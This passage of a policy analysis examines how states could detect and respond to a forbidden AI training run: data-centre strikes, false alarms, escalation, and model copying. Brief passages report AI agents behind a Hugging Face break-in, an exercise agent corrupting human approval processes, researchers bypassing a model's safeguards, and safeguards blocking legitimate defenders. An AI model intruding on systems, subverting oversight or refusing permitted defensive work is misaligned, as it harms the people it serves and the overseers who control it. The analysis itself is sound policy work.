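Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran might have been able to restart a few centrifuges within months and still have needed years to rebuild its large plants. The governments that carried out the strikes also had an interest in a high estimate. Inspectors could no longer locate with confidence Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, which added to the uncertainty. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, so nobody will find out how long Iran would have needed to recover from the June strikes alone.

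### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Until 2026 nobody had good evidence of what bombing does to a large commercial data centre. On 1 March, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centres, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

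Besides breaking walls, the drone strikes disrupted the power supply, and water from fire suppression caused further damage, according to an AWS report quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. In the Emirates, it lost two of three at once. Standard recovery plans did not work because they rely on another zone in the same region, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. About 60 services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and several banks and payment firms reported disruptions.

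AWS expected a long recovery from the start, and its outlook then worsened. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. In April, the region lost a second zone and became unavailable. By the end of the month, full recovery looked likely to take nearly six months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or the data held only in one of the Emirati zones. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) adds that AWS would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

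Customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Most restored backups or copied data that was still accessible, then restarted in other regions. In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to leave after the first damage in March, and most had gone before the April disruption, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The first attack therefore made the later one less harmful by giving customers a warning.

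A violator would find it harder to move its work. AWS could offer its customers data centres in 39 regions around the world, but a laboratory under sanctions would need 3,000 idle AI chips, connected by a fast network, in a place the responders could not reach. Even lawful buyers have trouble finding such capacity. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, says that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity is.

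The length of the outage also doesn't prove that the drones destroyed most of the servers. Structural damage, water or power loss can close a building whose machines still work. A violator in a hurry could move the surviving machines somewhere else.

### A data centre compared with an enrichment plant

| | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can stay secret for years, as Iran's plant near Qom did until 2009 | Large sites are hard to hide; small ones resemble other data centres |
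| Hardening | Fordow lies deep inside a mountain | Usually an ordinary building above ground |
| Power and cooling | Centrifuges may break if power fails abruptly | Work stops at once, but the chips usually survive |
| Spare capacity | Enrichment needs another plant with centrifuges | Training can continue on any suitable cluster that has a checkpoint |
| Replacement | Iran made its own centrifuges | A few foreign companies make the best chips; a large new site takes about two years |

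Big AI sites are easy for an attacker to find. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a huge data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. The site's location was not public, but Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed it. The laboratory in the opening case is much less conspicuous because its 3,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, need only about 4 megawatts, a fiftieth of what the first part of Stargate UAE will use.

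Such a small site could also keep running on diesel generators if the power grid were attacked. Generators producing 4.2 megawatts would burn roughly 27,000 litres of diesel a day, about one road tanker's load. To stop the run for good, responders would have to hit the building, or its generators and cooling equipment, and keep the operator from repairing them.

Many more governments could bomb a data centre than a plant inside a mountain. Ordinary data centres have guards, fences and cameras, which don't stop missiles. Iran disabled the AWS sites with drones, whereas the United States used twelve 13.6-tonne bombs, which no other country has, on the mountain plant at Fordow.

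How long a strike delays the model depends mainly on what the violator has left. Suppose the responders destroy all 3,000 chips on day 50, when 50 days of training remain, and the laboratory needs a week to restart on any reserve chips. In the rows without reserves, the laboratory takes six months to get 3,000 new chips running.

| What survives | Model finished |
|---|---|
| 3,000 reserve chips and a copy of the checkpoint | Day 107 |
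| 1,000 reserve chips and a copy of the checkpoint | Day 207 |
| A copy of the checkpoint, but no reserve chips | Day 280 |
| Neither | Day 330 |

### Force against a state that refuses to stop

Bombing is the one response that can physically stop a determined state within days. Unlike a service cut-off, it works on chips the violator owns, and it doesn't depend on the laboratory obeying an order. If the responders have a plan ready, the implementation delay is about a day and the effect lag is close to zero. If the decision takes ten days, the run in the opening case would stop around day 51, with almost half the training unfinished.

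Force can also make slower measures more effective. A chip ban would make the damage from a strike much harder to repair, just as it would with destructive sabotage. Foreign partners may also withdraw after a strike. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France, Iraq's main nuclear supplier before 1981, refused to help the program after the Osirak raid.

The threat of a strike may be credible. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Governments might accept similar risks if they come to see a forbidden AI model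 as that kind of threat.

That evidence comes mostly from targets without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but held back. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona site and missed by a wide margin. The United States and China have the strongest AI laboratories and large nuclear arsenals, so the states most able to break an AI agreement are also the most dangerous to bomb. Force is more plausible against a state without nuclear weapons, or against a data centre that a nuclear power uses in another country.

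The war has also changed how governments plan data centres. According to Reuters' sources, the Emirates will probably replace most of the planned 26-square-kilometre campus around Stargate UAE with data centres spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, mountain sites for the most sensitive data, air defences, and backup power and cooling. These precautions are sensible for a law-abiding state, but a state planning a violation could justify them in the same way.

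If a laboratory disperses its chips, a strike that misses one site may leave enough of them to finish the training run. Suppose the laboratory has spread its 3,000 chips evenly over four sites, and the responders find and destroy three of the sites on day 50. If the fourth site has the checkpoint, it can complete the remaining 50 days of work in 200 days, unless the responders find it first. In 1991 some Iraqi nuclear facilities survived weeks of bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed.

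Copies of the model also limit what a military strike can achieve. Once training ends, a copy of the finished weights can run on far fewer chips than training required, so bombing the data centre that produced them no longer takes the model away from the violator.

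## False alarms, escalation and the cost of acting quickly

A strike achieves little once the violator has copied the finished model, so responders have good reason to hurry. But if they hurry, they might attack a site that never broke the limit. In the opening case, ten days pass between the first evidence and confirmation, and a government could save those days only by acting on weaker evidence.

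### How much a positive test proves

Suppose monitors test 1,000 suspicious sites, and 20 of them (2 percent) really hide a prohibited training run. The test catches 90 percent of violations but also flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the other 980 sites. The probability that a flagged site is a violation is

18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27 percent

The monitors then check the 67 flagged sites with a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 16 violators and two or three innocent sites test positive again, so a site that tests positive twice has an 87 percent chance of being in violation. But requiring two positives misses nearly four of the 20 violators instead of two.

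The second result adds much less evidence if both tests produce false positives for the same reason, such as misreading the power load of an ordinary data centre. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false positives, only 40 percent of cases where both tests were positive would be actual violations.

The results also depend on how common violations are, so alarms are less reliable under an agreement that deters most cheating. If only two in 1,000 suspicious sites hid a violation, one positive would mean a 3 percent probability of a violation, and two positives would mean 39 percent.

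The parties could measure error rates together before any dispute. Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing to find out what a monitoring system detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

The table shows how much of a run would pass during a second test lasting 1, 10 or 39 days. One day might be enough to read a facility's logs remotely. Ten days is the delay in the opening case. A chemical weapons challenge inspection would take 39 days from the request to the final report.

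| Length of run | One-day test | Ten-day test | 39-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 days | 34% | Whole run | Whole run |
| 29 days | 3% | 34% | Whole run |
| 100 days | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 289 days | Under 1% | 3% | 13% |

### When the evidence is strong enough

Let p be the probability that the site is a violation, B the net benefit of acting against a real violation, and C the cost of acting against an innocent site. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when

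p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + B)

The table applies this rule to four responses. The values of B and C are hypothetical, and only their ratio matters.

| Response | C | B | Probability needed | One positive (27%) | Two positives (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 1 | 9 | 10% | Act | Act |
| Cutting off rented chips and services | 4 | 8 | 33% | Don't act | Act |
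| Strike on a state without nuclear weapons | 30 | 10 | 75% | Don't act | Act |
| Strike on a nuclear-armed state | 1,000 | 10 | 99% | Don't act | Don't act |

A pause needs much weaker evidence than a strike because responders can lift a mistaken pause after an innocent laboratory has lost some working time, but they can't undo deaths or a war. If governments struck every site with two positive tests, about one strike in eight would hit an innocent site. A strike on a nuclear-armed state might need a third independent positive, which would raise the probability of a real violation to just over 99 percent. But only 73 percent of real violations would test positive all three times.

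Waiting can raise the probability needed to justify a strike, because it lowers B. Suppose B is 10 for a strike on a state without nuclear weapons on day 40 of the opening case, and falls in proportion to the training left. By day 70, B is 5 and the probability needed is 86 percent; by day 85, B is 2.5 and the probability needed is 92 percent. Two positives would therefore justify a strike on day 70 but not on day 85, although the evidence hasn't changed. If the strike would destroy every checkpoint, B would instead stay high until the violator had a usable model elsewhere, then drop suddenly.

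The rule compares acting now with never acting, but responders can often test again before deciding. They can also pause the run during the test and lift the pause if the result is negative. With the table's values for a pause, pausing at once is better only if waiting for the test would lose more than about 32 percent of the benefit. In the opening case, the ten-day test would take 14 percent of the 70 days left at detection, so the responders should test before pausing. In a 29-day run with 20 days left, waiting for the same test would lose half the benefit, so they should pause at once. Responders may not know which kind of run they are facing. If they thought both equally likely, pausing at once and testing first would be almost equally good.

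Responders can impose a pause only if they control the chips, for instance through a cloud provider or offline licences. Otherwise they have to ask the accused government for one. An innocent government has some reason to agree to a short pause, but it may refuse in order to protect secrets, so a refusal does not prove a violation.

### Five false alarms

The table lists five cases in which governments or their warning systems reported a threat that wasn't there, or greatly overstated one.

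| Case | Time until correction | Action before correction |
|---|---|---|
| US missile warning, November 1979 | 8 minutes | Fighters and a command aircraft take off |
| US missile warning, June 1980 | Minutes | Bomber crews start their engines |
| Soviet missile warning, September 1983 | About 20 minutes | None |
| North Korean site at Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | About 8 months after public accusations | Negotiations |
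| Iraq's suspected weapons, 2002–03 | 2 years after the invasion | Invasion |

The United States had a lot of experience dismissing missile warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), counted 3,703 routine reviews of sensor signals between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 reviews of possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a conference of senior commanders. Their causes were a falling rocket body, simulated data in a live computer, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip. No alarm reached the last stage, a conference that includes the president.

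In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, according to the National Security Archive. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board (*The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

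On 3 June 1980, a display at US Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. All the command posts dismissed the warning within minutes because satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no plausible pattern, and the counts differed between posts. A 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment had been replacing zeros with twos. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and crews started their engines again.

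These alarms ended quickly because independent sensors were already in place to detect the same missiles. Fast communication alone would not have helped. After the rocket-body alarm of October 1979, White House military aide William Odom wrote in a memo that he could have reached President Carter instantly, but only with data too uncertain for a confident decision (National Security Archive, 1979).

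Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that officials might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by how complacent officials had become about frequent false alarms. Monitors of an AI agreement could become complacent in the same way and ignore a real violation.

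In September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and didn't trust the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Todd DePastino, writing for a veterans' group, says Petrov decided within five minutes and then waited 15 more to learn whether he was right. Dismissing an alarm because it doesn't fit the expected pattern would miss a violator that deliberately behaved in an unexpected way.

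The evidence at Kumchang-ri was a huge underground excavation with dams nearby. US officials suspected nuclear work, and in October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed the site would hold a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department officer, blamed press reports about the site on intelligence officials who wanted to influence American policy. He urged an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

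North Korea refused access in November and later asked for $300 million. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on a visit. A team of 14 reached the site 65 days later and spent three days there. It found bare rock tunnels with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). The United States announced on 25 June that the site broke no agreement. After the inspection, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million (NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*), though the United States insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian.

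Nearly all the delay at Kumchang-ri came from negotiating access, which an AI agreement could settle in advance. The inspectors' finding also covered only what they could see at the time. FAS's *Kumchangni* notes that North Korea could have adapted the tunnels for nuclear work later, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) identified a probable site for testing high explosives in the same area. Likewise, an inspection that found no violation at a data centre would not rule out a prohibited run there a month later.

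Inspectors already had access to Iraq, where UN teams had returned in November 2002 to look for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. On 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of the suspected mobile or underground weapons plants and that the remaining work would take months (Blix 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, after 111 days of inspections, and the American-led invasion began the next day.

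The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but it was already destroying them under UN supervision. The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush had set up, concluded that US intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had not made clear how much they were assuming, and that the president's daily briefings repeated doubtful data. Readers can mistake several reports based on one doubtful source for several independent positive tests.

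More inspections might not have prevented the Iraq war. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) remarked that American patience seemed to run out at about the time Iraq began to cooperate more actively. A second test can prevent a mistaken response only if the government will wait for the result and accept it.

### How a response could escalate

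The harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how the accused state reacts. Most of the recent evidence comes from exercises about Taiwan or other territorial disputes, so it applies only loosely to a limit on AI training.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises are closer to the subject. Participants play senior US officials who meet after an AI-related crisis and recommend a response to the president. One RAND report covers four runs of a single scenario, which are enough to reveal disagreements and gaps in a government's plans but too few to establish how often officials would choose force. The exercises also leave out the rival government's response.

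George Mason University's Schar Strategic Gaming Project ran a 2026 simulation with teams for China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. The China team was too confident that Japan and the United States would back down, and its provocations led to major retaliation and an escalation it would have preferred to avoid. A state that breaks an AI agreement could misjudge the other parties in the same way, especially if they had tolerated earlier violations.

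Human judgment does not always restrain a response. In a December 2024 exercise on a Taiwan crisis, humans and an AI system each played the US National Security Council. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the humans kept escalating and signalled that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. But this was a single game, so the difference may have come from the particular players or model.

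Other experiments use AI models in place of human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the two in a simulated US–China crisis and warned that models may only be imitating human language. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players and argued that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in such games. These experiments are better evidence of the risks of delegating decisions to AI than of how a cabinet would respond to a violation.

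*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of a Hoover Institution wargame, played by political staffers and China specialists, in which an AI-enabled defensive system makes a crisis escalate out of control. The escalation was written into the scenario, so the game illustrates how it could happen but not how likely it is.

Cyber operations appear less likely to escalate, judging by the exercises that War on the Rocks and MIRI describe. However, the victim of a secret attack may hold back only because it doesn't know who attacked it.

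A government can also blame the wrong party for an attack. OpenAI itself took nine days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. A government that found such agents in its networks during a dispute over a training run might blame the other state. Responders would then need to check who was behind the attack as well as whether the training violation was real.

### Responses that need no decision

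An automatic trigger carries out a response as soon as the evidence meets an agreed standard. In the opening case, it would remove the ten days of decision time, so the fastest response would take effect on day 60 instead of day 70. To stop a 2.9-day run before it ends, a halt would have to be automatic or nearly so.

Automation can also make a threat more believable. The paused leader in Gan's model might fear the race too much to restart by choice, but an automatic restart would remove that choice. However, if deterrence failed or the alarm was false, the leader would be committed to the race it had hoped to avoid.

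In the example of 1,000 sites, a trigger that reacted to one positive result would stop 49 innocent sites, and one that required two would stop two or three. False alarms also weaken deterrence, as Lippitz and Strait's condition implies. If there was a 20 percent chance that a false alarm would start a race against a complying country, the chance of discovery needed for deterrence in Gan's main example would rise from 32 to 45 percent.

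Rivals and violators could also manipulate automatic triggers. A rival could forge the signals that set off a trigger to stop a lawful laboratory. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a Taiwan crisis by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent moved from disrupting systems to corrupting the data used for decisions. The agent's targets included human approval processes, so leaving the final decision to a person wouldn't fully prevent manipulation. A violator could also learn the trigger's exact conditions and stay just below them.

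The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s automated a far more dangerous response. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leaders. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

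Until June 1980, the US bomber force had an almost automatic rule for a much milder step, which required its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After the false alarms, under most conditions he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own data. Starting the engines was easy to reverse, but even a reversible step can worry a rival. After the alarm of November 1979, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

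Some responses could need more human involvement than others. Breaking Defense reports that the US Army explored this idea in a recent exercise about a cyber war in 2027, with executives from 14 technology companies and members of US Cyber Command. The Army is considering a policy that would give defensive AI agents more freedom when attacks come too fast for people to approve each step.

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, make a similar distinction for AI incidents. They would alert other countries immediately, before anyone confirms harm, if model weights leak, a developer loses control of a system, or a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. Other incidents would go through an assessment first. An unnecessary alert does little harm, so weak evidence can justify one.

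An AI agreement could automate its early steps in the same way. One positive test could trigger an alert and an inspection, plus a short pause if the run might end before the inspectors finish. A second positive test could extend the pause and cut off access to rented chips unless enough parties voted against it. Political leaders would still have to decide whether to strike, but they could have the plans ready by then.

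## What can still be done once the model is trained

On day 50 of the opening case, a copy of the checkpoint is of little use to anyone who lacks another 3,000 chips and 50 days to finish the training. By day 100 the training is complete, and anyone with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

Copying the trained model takes minutes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes, or an employee could carry it out of the building on a portable drive. A checkpoint is several times larger because it also holds the data needed to resume training. A laboratory that feared theft might have kept only one copy, but responders considering bombing the training site after day 100 couldn't assume it had.

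### How many copies a cluster can run

The finished model still needs chips, and its strategic effect depends on how many copies run, for how long and on what tasks. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights fits on 16 of them with some room left for work in progress. The 16 chips can handle many tasks at once, because each time they read the weights from memory they can use them for all the tasks together. Suppose they handle 100, and each task advances by 30 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If a "copy" means the model working on one task, then

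copies at work = (number of chips ÷ 16) × 100

with the number in brackets rounded down. The last column of the table assumes that a task takes a million tokens, which one copy produces in about nine hours.

| H100 chips | Sets of 16 | Copies at work | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 260 |
| 300 | 18 | 1,800 | 4,700 |
| 3,000 | 187 | 18,700 | 48,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 625,000 | 1.6 million |

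These figures could be off by a factor of several, since a smaller model or better software would allow more copies and long documents would allow fewer. But they show that losing chips affects training and running a model differently. A laboratory that loses 90 percent of its chips halfway through training needs 500 days to finish the remaining 50 days of work. If it loses them after training ends, it can still run 1,800 copies of the model the same day.

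Some purposes would require far more than 1,800 copies. A state that wanted the model to do much of the office work in a large economy might need millions, and each million would take 160,000 chips. The violator in the opening case would have to buy or build most of those chips before it could run that many copies, which gives a chip ban time to work.

### When a few copies are enough

A cyber operation needs far fewer chips. AI agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face from start to finish, according to the company's account in DW. Even several hundred agents would need only about 100 chips. Under these assumptions, a violator could run 100 copies of the forbidden model on the 16 chips in the table's top row. That is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, so inspectors would have no reason to visit.

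AI research falls in between. The laboratory in the opening case could use 300 of its chips to run 1,800 copies of the model as researchers and programmers, and keep the other 2,700 for their experiments. Taking away chips would slow the experiments much more than it would reduce the number of researchers. Most of these experiments can stay below the treaty's training limit, so the laboratory could use the forbidden model to improve its methods without starting another prohibited run.

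Companies already use unreleased models internally. OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. A violator would not need to release its model to use it, and might start using it before training ended.

### Models that owners tried to withdraw

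Owners have tried to take back published weights several times, and copies survived each time. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights on a public forum within about a week. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it by then and re-uploaded it elsewhere.

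Microsoft had the same problem with VibeVoice, a set of models that generate speech. Microsoft (2025) removed the code for one of them on 5 September, 11 days after publication, because people had misused it. According to *vibevoice-models*, somebody had uploaded a copy of the largest version the day before the removal. That page still offers the set for download.

Google's Gemma had spread widely before Google acted. Blackburn (2025), a US senator, complained that after the model made false statements about her, Google only removed it from one of the company's own websites. She wrote that users had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had built its weights into hundreds of applications.

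The owner of a hosted model can still cut off access or change its safeguards after release, because customers send their requests to the owner's computers and never receive the weights. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after their release, Anthropic cut off every customer within hours. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic added a new filter before bringing the model back, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the filter blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Users who have downloaded published weights can decline such an update. They can also remove the safeguards that came with the weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

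News reports sometimes describe unauthorised access to a hosted model as a leak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that outsiders had reached an earlier Mythos model by guessing its location. An owner can block this kind of access but can't take back a file that somebody has copied.

The Fable 5 case is a poor guide to a treaty violation, however, because Anthropic kept the weights throughout and later restored the service. In the opening case the laboratory owns the model, so pressure on it might end its service to foreign customers but would leave its own use untouched. Withdrawing a single model may also remove little capability. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because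 it wanted the order lifted, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison.

The published models are also an imperfect guide. Strangers copied them because anyone could, whereas a secret project would probably give few people access to its weights. There might therefore be few copies, but the people holding them would work for the violator and have strong reasons to hide them.

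### Limits on running the model

Responders can limit inference with the same tools they would use against training, such as closing cloud accounts, withholding offline licences, sabotage and strikes. A ban on new chips would also limit how many copies of the model the violator can run in later years.

A limit on chips also limits what each copy can do. Models that reason at length before answering do better with more computation, and Daley points out that the extra computation can add capabilities without a new training run. If the hardest problems take ten times as many tokens, the figures in the table's last column fall to a tenth. The laboratory would have to choose between many ordinary tasks and a few difficult ones.

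A ban on running a model is harder to enforce than a ban on training one, because a chip that runs a forbidden model behaves much like one that runs a permitted model. A training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, which inspectors can recognise from power use and network traffic, but copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings that never communicate. Inspectors would have to find out which weights each cluster had loaded, which could mean checking hospitals, banks and ministries that use AI lawfully. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a halt on the deployment of advanced AI as well as its development, so the halt would need such checks even if nobody had cheated.

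### Sealing or deleting the weights

The other parties could demand that the violator delete the model. A government that agreed could delete it within a day or two. Inspectors could confirm that a drive held the forbidden model and then watch technicians shred the drive.

Inspectors could not confirm that a given copy of the model was the last one. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so nothing in the weights shows how many copies exist. Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium a reactor should have produced with the amount a country declares, as they did in North Korea in 1992, but a hidden copy of a model creates no such discrepancy. Network records might show a terabyte leaving the building, but the laboratory keeps those records, and they wouldn't show a drive carried out in a bag.

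Announcing a deletion in advance makes copying more likely. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before the models were removed. Users organised an archive, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that over 5,000 of the models had reappeared on another platform. A violating government given a week's notice of an inspection could make about 750 copies of its model over a single 10-gigabit connection.

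Even complete deletion of the forbidden model might not remove everything the laboratory had gained, because the laboratory could train a permitted model on answers the forbidden one had written. Microsoft AI did something similar to recover from its failed run. A demand for deletion should therefore include the forbidden model's stored outputs.

Sealed storage is a milder demand than deletion. The laboratory would encrypt the weights, and the parties would divide the key so that nobody could use it alone. The violator might be more willing to cooperate because it would not lose its investment if a later agreement permitted the model. The parties could also compare the sealed model with any suspicious system they found later. But the sealed copy could be stolen, and sealing, like deletion, does not rule out a hidden copy.

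Either demand still makes the violation harder to continue. If the government has declared the model gone, any later sign of its use is evidence of a new and much clearer violation, and anyone running a hidden copy has to keep it off every chip that inspectors can see.

### Preparing defences and restarting research

If responders can't take the model away, they can try to reduce the damage it could do. To defend against cyberattacks, operators can install pending updates and disconnect critical systems within hours or days, though replacing old equipment in a power grid takes years.

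Defenders would also want capable models. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the company's requests because the requests resembled an attack. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers, according to a passage quoted beneath Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a letter that month, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. If an agreement caps everyone's models, the states that comply will have weaker models than a state that cheats, unless the agreement lets them exceed the cap for defence after a confirmed violation.

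Other threats are harder to prepare for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, especially biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Developing new vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment takes months at best, so these measures help only if governments began them before the violation.

Responders who mainly fear the violator's advantage can also resume their own program, as the paused leader does in Gan's model. If they restart on day 100 with 30,000 chips, they can match the violator's training computation in ten days. The later stages of training, which extra chips speed up less, would probably add several weeks. A well-prepared responder might therefore have an equivalent model around day 140, giving the violator a lead of about 40 days.

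Stealing the forbidden model could be faster. An insider could hand the weights to a foreign government, a risk Transformer raises about American laboratories, and the transfer would take 13 minutes. If the responders already have someone inside, theft would restore the balance between the states almost at once. But it would also double the number of states that have the model, which is a worse outcome for governments that signed the agreement because they feared the model itself.

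### Penalties after the model is finished

To deter the next violator, a penalty has to be larger than the gain from a successful breakout, which is 0.7 in Gan's payoffs. If the next violator thinks the penalty is only 50 percent likely, the penalty has to exceed 1.4.

Responders can announce a penalty within days of a decision, but sanctions may take years to impose its full cost. Other governments will be watching to see whether the violator keeps both its model and its trade. Responders could make sanctions relief depend on the violator giving up some of its AI chips and opening its data centres to inspectors. This is easier to verify than deletion of the model, because a chip that inspectors have removed can't also be running somewhere else.

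### Whether a lead of weeks could be decisive

The value of a 40-day lead depends largely on how fast the model can improve AI itself. If it sped up the laboratory's research tenfold, the laboratory would do 400 days' worth of ordinary research in that time, and the responders would be more than a year behind when they finished their own version. If the research produced a better model within those 40 days, that model could speed up the work further. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, fear that a small lead could turn into control over every other state.

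The result changes a great deal if the model speeds up only part of the work. Suppose half of the laboratory's research time goes into waiting for experiments, which depend on its 3,000 chips and don't get any faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8

and 40 days produce about 73 days of ordinary research. The laboratory's lead still grows, but the responders have weeks to catch up instead of facing a gap of a year. Nobody has measured this share for a model more capable than today's. It could also shrink if the model learned to design experiments that needed less computation.

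A state that leads in AI must also turn that lead into power over other states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that AI could enable a decisive military advantage. But in its scenario of an American national project, it lists keeping the lead and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate challenges. The paper's open research questions include how a project might turn a lead into such an advantage.

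Slow adoption is the main reason to expect that a short lead would leave time to respond. New weapons need factories, materials and testing, and a large build-up would be visible to satellites. Armed forces and companies also have to change how they work before they can rely on a new system. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones. This lead has not given the United States control over China. But a country that already had automated factories and large data centres could act on a model's advice much sooner than one that had to build them.

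Experience with existing models is only weak evidence about a model that outperforms people at nearly everything. It is more relevant to the opening case, where the forbidden run is one-fiftieth the size of Grok 4's and would probably not produce such a model. In that case, a lead of weeks might be enough for a damaging cyber operation, which needs few chips and no factories, but hardly enough to rebuild an army.

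The dispute also affects whether states would accept an agreement and keep to it. Daley argues that two rivals have reason to accept monitoring if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be decisive and lasting, the state that is behind might still welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to join. A government that came to believe after signing that such a lead would be decisive and lasting would be more tempted to cheat. Responders who shared that belief would be under more pressure to strike before day 100, even on weak evidence.

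## What draft AI agreements provide for after detection

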